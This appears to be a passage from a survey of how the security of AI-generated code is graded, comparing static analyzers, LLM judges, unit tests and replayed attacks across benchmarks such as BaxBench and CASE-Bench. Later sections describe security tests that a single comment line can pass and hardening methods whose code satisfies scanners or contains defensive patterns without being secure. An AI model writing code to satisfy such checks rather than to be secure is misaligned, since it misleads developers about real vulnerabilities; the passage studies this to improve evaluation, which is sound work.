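Dai and colleagues ran three analyzers on programs that a SafeCoder-hardened Qwen2.5-Coder wrote for BigCodeBench. CodeQL rated 99% of them secure, Bandit 75% and Bearer 65%. The analyzers also gave different results on whether hardening helped. When GPT-4o was hardened with PromSec, its security rate rose from 64.0% to 68.6% as measured by Bearer, fell from 74.8% to 74.5% as measured by Bandit, and stayed at 99.0% as measured by CodeQL.

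To see which was closest to the truth, the researchers inspected by hand a random sample of programs that SVEN-hardened Mistral had written for SecCodePLT+. They also used two large language models to judge the same programs. The paper's text gives the sample size as 44, but every row of its table adds up to 42. The researchers found 21 of those 42 programs vulnerable and 21 secure.

| Checker | Vulnerable programs caught, of 21 | Secure programs flagged, of 21 | Security rate it would report |
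|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 | 95% |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 | 88% |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-72B as judge | 20 | 18 | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 21 | 21 | 0% |

The true rate was 50%. Bearer came nearest, but only because its 12 misses and 6 false alarms partly cancelled out. The Llama judge flagged all 42 programs. The Qwen judge flagged 38 and reported a leak through logging in a program that logged nothing. No checker labelled more than 24 programs correctly, while random guessing would get 21 right on average.

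The sample is small and covers one hardened model. Catching 2 of 21 is compatible with a true catch rate of about 1% to 30%. The human labels are also debatable. The paper's main example of a vulnerability that CodeQL missed is a program that runs a shell script chosen by the user, but the task asks for a function that runs a given backup script, so another reviewer might not count it as a vulnerability.

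### What scanner errors do to secure-pass@1

Let J be the true share of programs that work and are secure, and V the share that work but are vulnerable. If a checker catches a share r of vulnerable programs and wrongly flags a share f of secure ones, the score it produces is:

```
measured joint rate = J × (1 − f) + V × (1 − r)
```

Suppose that 40 of a model's 100 programs work and are secure, and another 20 work but are vulnerable. One hardening method fixes ten of the 20 vulnerable programs, while another breaks ten of them and fixes none. The table applies the error rates from the hand-checked sample.

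| Checker | Before hardening | Ten programs fixed | Ten programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| True joint rate | 40.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| CodeQL | 58.1% | 59.0% | 49.0% |
| Bandit | 53.3% | 53.8% | 44.8% |
| Bearer | 40.0% | 41.4% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B as judge | 6.7% | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When correctness stays the same, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by r − f, which is 0.10 for CodeQL and 0.14 for Bearer. A true gain of ten points therefore shows up as only 1 point with CodeQL and 1.4 points with Bearer. If hardening breaks only vulnerable programs, the developer loses no correct and secure programs, but the joint score measured with CodeQL drops by nine points because CodeQL had been counting most of the broken programs as secure. These calculations assume that the error rates are the same before and after hardening, which may not hold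 if the method changes the style of the code.

Dai and colleagues retested the four hardening methods and counted a program as secure only if all three analyzers passed it. On the hand-checked sample, that rule would catch between 9 and 14 of the 21 vulnerable programs, depending on how much the analyzers' findings overlap, so at least a third would still pass. Some of the joint-score losses in those retests may therefore come from vulnerable programs that stopped working.

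### Scanners checked against real attacks

*A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) makes a much larger comparison. Its benchmark, CASE-Bench, has 145 tasks from 51 open-source projects, each built around a previously reported vulnerability. A model rewrites the affected code, and the benchmark runs functional tests and then replays a real attack. The researchers also ran two analyzers, CodeQL and Joern, on the 28,984 programs that passed the functional tests, using queries chosen for each weakness.

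| Working programs | Attack failed | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzers found nothing | 5,138 | 8,778 |
| Analyzers raised an alarm | 1,901 | 13,167 |

The attack succeeded against 63% of the programs that the analyzers had passed. Out of all 49,590 programs, including broken ones, the joint rate is 28.1% when security is measured with the analyzers and 14.2% when it is measured with the attacks. Many of the flaws that the analyzers missed were subtle, such as an off-by-one error in a data size check. Some of the 1,901 alarms on programs that withstood the attack may point to flaws that the attack did not trigger.

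The analyzers did better on human-written code with known vulnerabilities, missing 17% of the original vulnerable versions compared with 40% of the model-written programs that the attack broke. A scanner's record on known vulnerabilities may therefore overstate how well it catches a model's new mistakes. Santos de Moura and colleagues describe an earlier result consistent with this: the SecurityEval team found the intended weakness in 73.84% of Copilot's programs by hand, while CodeQL found it in 18.46%.

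The choice of grader also changed the ranking of methods in CASE-Bench, which compares 13 ways of selecting project code to show the model. The rankings by analyzer and by attack had a correlation of 0.56, so roughly one pair of methods in five switched order. *SoK* describes much reported security as "a property of the checker rather than of the code".

Tests that attack a program also give wrong results, mostly by passing insecure code. For 40 tasks, Yu, Fan and colleagues wrote three variants of each attack, for example by encoding the dangerous input differently. The variants broke 7.3% of the programs that had resisted the original attack. *CWE-bench* (2026) points out that an attack can also fail because the feature it targets is disabled.

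### The CodeSecEval audit

Tessa and colleagues applied scanners, a model judge and unit tests to the output of three hardening methods. They used CodeSecEval, a set of 180 Python tasks whose unit tests check function and security together. The table shows shares of all programs requested.

| Result | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure according to CodeQL | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
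| Secure according to Bandit | 61.2% | 54.6% | 80.7% |
| Secure according to GPT-4o | 7.0% | 10.1% | 20.6% |
| Passed the unit tests | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Ran, but failed a test | 27.6% | 33.4% | 26.7% |
| Did not run correctly | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |
| No program produced | 20.6% | 26.6% | 0% |

The paper concludes that static analyzers overestimate security by a factor of 7 to 21, but this factor compares the share of programs rated secure with the share that are both secure and correct. A program with an ordinary bug but no vulnerability passes CodeQL and fails the unit tests, and both results are correct. The category "ran, but failed a test" includes both wrong answers and vulnerabilities, so the results don't show how many vulnerabilities CodeQL missed.

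GPT-4o's figures are closest to the unit test results, but this is weak evidence that it judges well. It labelled 91% of SVEN's finished programs insecure. When few programs pass the tests, a judge that flags nearly everything will get close to the right total even if it misjudges individual programs.

The paper also gives "consensus" rates of 7.0%, 10.2% and 15.5%, which it describes as the share of programs that pass every analyzer, the model judge and the unit tests. These rates cannot be correct as described, because they are higher than the 5.8%, 3.0% and 13.3% that passed the unit tests alone. The SVEN and SafeCoder figures almost match GPT-4o's, so the calculation may have left out the unit tests. Only the unit-test row gives a usable joint rate.

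These low scores don't show that the methods caused the failures, because Tessa and colleagues ran no unhardened models on CodeSecEval. Their only scores for such models come from HumanEval, a different set of tasks. The three methods also ran on different models (CodeGen, CodeLlama and GPT-3.5-Turbo), so the table can't be used to rank them either.

Some of the failures come from the tests. One request is for a function that decodes a login token and loads it with Python's pickle library. The unit test supplies a token in JSON, which pickle cannot read. It also requires the function to respond to a forged token by returning a sentence about an exception, when a programmer would normally raise the exception. A program that follows the request will therefore fail. In another case, PromSec produced a working script that generates a strong encryption key, but the script failed the test because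 the code was not inside a function with the required name, which a developer could fix in seconds.

### Which outputs count

Tessa and colleagues included failed and refused requests in the denominator when they calculated security rates. Leaving these requests out would have raised SafeCoder's security rate, as measured by CodeQL, from 64.8% to 88.3% without any change to the code.

Exclusion rules can move the security rate and the joint rate in opposite directions. Suppose a model receives 100 requests, refuses 20, and answers 15 with code that does not parse. Of the other 65 programs, 30 work and are secure, 15 work but are vulnerable, 15 are broken but secure, and 5 are broken and vulnerable. A scanner reports no weaknesses in a refusal, and usually none in code it cannot parse.

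| Rule | Security rate | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count all 100 requests | 80% | 30% |
| Leave out refusals | 75% | 37.5% |
| Leave out refusals and code that does not parse | 69% | 46% |

Excluding code that does not compile, as He and Vechev do, does not in itself inflate a model's security score, because it stops unusable output from counting as secure. But if hardening makes a model refuse more often or write more code that does not parse, the exclusions hide that damage, and the programs that remain may come from easier tasks.

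Constrained decoding raises the same question, because Fu and colleagues scored only the programs that met their constraints. If a decoder meets its constraints once in five attempts and half of the programs that meet them are both correct and secure, the joint rate is 50% per finished program but 10% per attempt. The first figure matters to someone who can wait for retries, and the second to someone who asks only once.

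Refusals can affect close rankings. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding agents on 450 tasks and counted every missing attempt as a failure. Claude Fable 5 came first, with code that was both correct and secure on 113 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol came second with 111. Anthropic's safety filter had rejected some of Fable 5's attempts. Counting these as failures is reasonable if the aim is to measure what a user receives, but they are not evidence about the security of the code that Fable 5 does write.

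Security tests can also fail to finish, for example because the program crashes before the attack reaches it. CASE-Bench counts a program as secure only if the attack runs to completion without effect, and it repeats runs that fail for technical reasons. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports unfinished cases on BaxBench in a separate column. It also reports the share of working programs that are secure and the share of fully attacked programs, working or not, that an attack broke. These two figures have different denominators, so they do not add up to 100%.

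### Security tests that a comment can pass

Wu and colleagues took many of their tasks from CVE-Factory, a collection of reproducible vulnerabilities with tests. Five security experts found those tests unfit for grading. Many of the tests checked the text of the code without running it, for example by searching for a keyword from the official fix. Adding one comment line was enough to pass one of these tests, even though the vulnerability remained.

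The experts replaced the tests with real attacks and then tried to fool them. They took each vulnerable program, pasted in every line of the official fix as a comment, and rejected any security test that passed the result. CASE-Bench's builders used similar controls. Taken together, the two projects amount to a checklist for joint benchmarks:

| Program to try | Expected result | What a surprise reveals |
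|---|---|---|
| Original vulnerable code | Works, attack succeeds | The attack is too weak, or a functional test requires the fix |
| Officially fixed code | Works, attack fails | The fix breaks a functional test, or the attack reports false alarms |
| Another secure solution, by someone who has not seen the fix | Works, attack fails | The tests accept only one way of solving the task |
| Code that refuses every request | Fails functional tests | The functional tests are too weak |
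| Vulnerable code with the fix added as comments | Attack succeeds | The security test reads text and ignores behaviour |

These controls find real faults. CASE-Bench had to strengthen the functional tests for 6 of its 145 tasks to reject code that refuses everything. The independent secure solution passed on 143 tasks. Wu and colleagues tested 762 candidate tasks with an agent that changes nothing, and required it to fail both kinds of test. It did not fail both on eight tasks, mostly because the service could not start without the missing code, so there was no running service to attack.

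Because of that last requirement, an empty program lowers the security rate on their benchmark, though it would count as secure under most graders. The joint rate is unaffected, since an empty program doesn't count as both correct and secure under either rule.

Wu and colleagues also looked at individual tests from other benchmarks. A file-deletion test in SALLM checks for an expected error message but not whether the protected file still exists, so a program could delete the file, print the message and pass. A test in SusVibes checks whether the code calls a particular protective function, so a program that solves the problem another way could fail. In contrast, a path-traversal test in CWEval creates real files, runs the program and checks the result. These single examples don't show how common such faults are in each benchmark.

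### Tests that run the code but miss the fault

Benchmark builders often report coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. High coverage does not mean the tests would detect a mistake. For example, if the folder check in the safe version of `read_file` lost its separator, it would also allow files from `/safe_old`. A test that reads a permitted file and another that requests `../etc/passwd` would together run every line, but the faulty version would pass both.

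Mutation testing directly measures how well tests detect faults, by planting small faults in a correct program and counting how many the tests catch. *SWE-ABS* (2026) explains that tests can miss a fault because a faulty program can follow the same path through the code as a correct one and produce a wrong result that no test checks.

*LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of changes to large software systems, started with tests that caught 61% of 1,688 planted faults. Adding tests written by coding agents raised this to 96%, but raised line coverage only from 60% to 79%. *HardSecBench* (2026), a benchmark of code for hardware, discarded every task whose tests caught fewer than half of the planted faults. The tests for the remaining tasks had average coverage of 92.5% but caught only 70.2% of the faults.

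Neither study tested CWEval or BaxBench, so the figures do not apply to those benchmarks, but the direction of the error does. Weak functional or security tests raise the joint score because they count some broken programs as correct or some vulnerable programs as secure. For this reason, Santos de Moura and colleagues call code that passes its functional tests "functionally plausible".

### An audit of BaxBench by model-written tests

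von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBaxBuilder*, had GPT-5 write new functional tests and attacks for all 28 BaxBench applications without seeing the experts' versions. They then ran both sets on the same programs.

The two sets of functional tests agreed on 80.9% of programs. Agreement was unusually poor on four applications, where the researchers found two wrong tests and two ambiguous specifications in BaxBench. A wrong test lowers every model's score, so it affects scores more than rankings. The models ranked in the same order under both sets of tests.

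The model-written attacks flagged security flaws in more than twice as many programs as BaxBench's expert-written attacks did. Manual review suggests that most of the extra findings are real, as the researchers judged only one of the 71 new security tests unsound. The new tests checked the same weakness more thoroughly in 11 applications and covered additional weaknesses in 6, such as letting an attacker run system commands where the experts had tested only for path traversal. But among 2,227 working programs, they missed 164 that BaxBench's attacks had caught, mostly because they did not look for passwords stored as plain text.

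Tests for resource exhaustion (CWE-400), which try to overwhelm a server, were unreliable in both sets. They often penalized programs for not enforcing a limit that was not in the specification. Von Arx and colleagues left these tests out of their main results and corrected the two wrong functional tests. With these changes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 81% correctness and a joint score of 60% on BaxBench. This joint score is not comparable with the 37% that led the original ranking in early 2025, because the newer score excludes resource exhaustion attacks.

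Whether a set of attacks covers an application adequately is partly a matter of opinion, and human reviewers in the same study often disagreed about it.

Letting a model write the tests could favour that model. To check, von Arx and colleagues built 40 new applications with one group of models and another 40 with a different group. Model rankings on the two sets correlated above 0.9, and neither group did systematically better on its own tasks. Wu and colleagues used Qwen3.8-Max to help write their tests and specifications, and report that it ranked in the middle of the models they tested. This is weaker evidence, because nobody knows where it would have ranked with tests from another source.

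### When models have seen the tasks

Von Arx and colleagues' new applications provide a partial check on whether memorised solutions inflate scores. On those meant to match BaxBench's difficulty, the best correctness rate was 84%, compared with 81% on BaxBench, so memorised solutions probably did not inflate the BaxBench rate much. The best joint score was 40%, compared with 60% on BaxBench, but the new applications also came with the stricter attacks, which could account for the drop.

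CASE-Bench rewrote 40 of its tasks so that the code looked different but behaved the same. Joint scores changed by at most 1.6 percentage points.

Memorized code can also lower a score. Wu and colleagues had experts review 20 failed attempts by each of six agents. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. Because the experts reviewed only failures, they could not tell how often memory supplied the fixed version. A leaked task can therefore raise or lower a joint score, depending on which version of the code the model remembers.

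### Methods that work towards the grader

PromSec's loop and SafeCoder's training data both relied on analyzers, so scoring these methods with the same kind of tool partly measures how well their code passes the tool's checks.

In Tessa and colleagues' results, a scanner score rose while the joint rate fell. They changed the wording of comments in the prompts and ran PromSec again. In one version, the share of programs that CodeQL rated secure rose from 98.5% to 99.6%. The share that passed the unit tests fell from 13.3% to 4.8%, and the share that did not run correctly rose from 60% to 76%. Broken code passes almost any scanner, and the higher score did not come from PromSec learning CodeQL's rules, because its loop did not use CodeQL in these tests.

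Code can also contain security checks without being secure. One CASE-Bench task comes from OpenEMR, a medical records system in which any logged-in user could once change a patient's record. Models following CodeGuarder's general security advice added a check that the user had logged in, but the attacker in the test had a login, so the check made no difference. Other programs required administrator rights, which locked out the clinician who should have had access. Only 1 of 18 programs was both correct and secure. Across the benchmark, static analysis ranked CodeGuarder more favourably than real attacks did, and Yu, Fan and colleagues attribute such differences to code that merely contains defensive patterns.

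This problem is smaller when the method has no access to the final grader, as with the hidden tests Liang and colleagues used. The same precaution applies to choosing settings. DuoSteer, for example, had smaller gains on held-out data.
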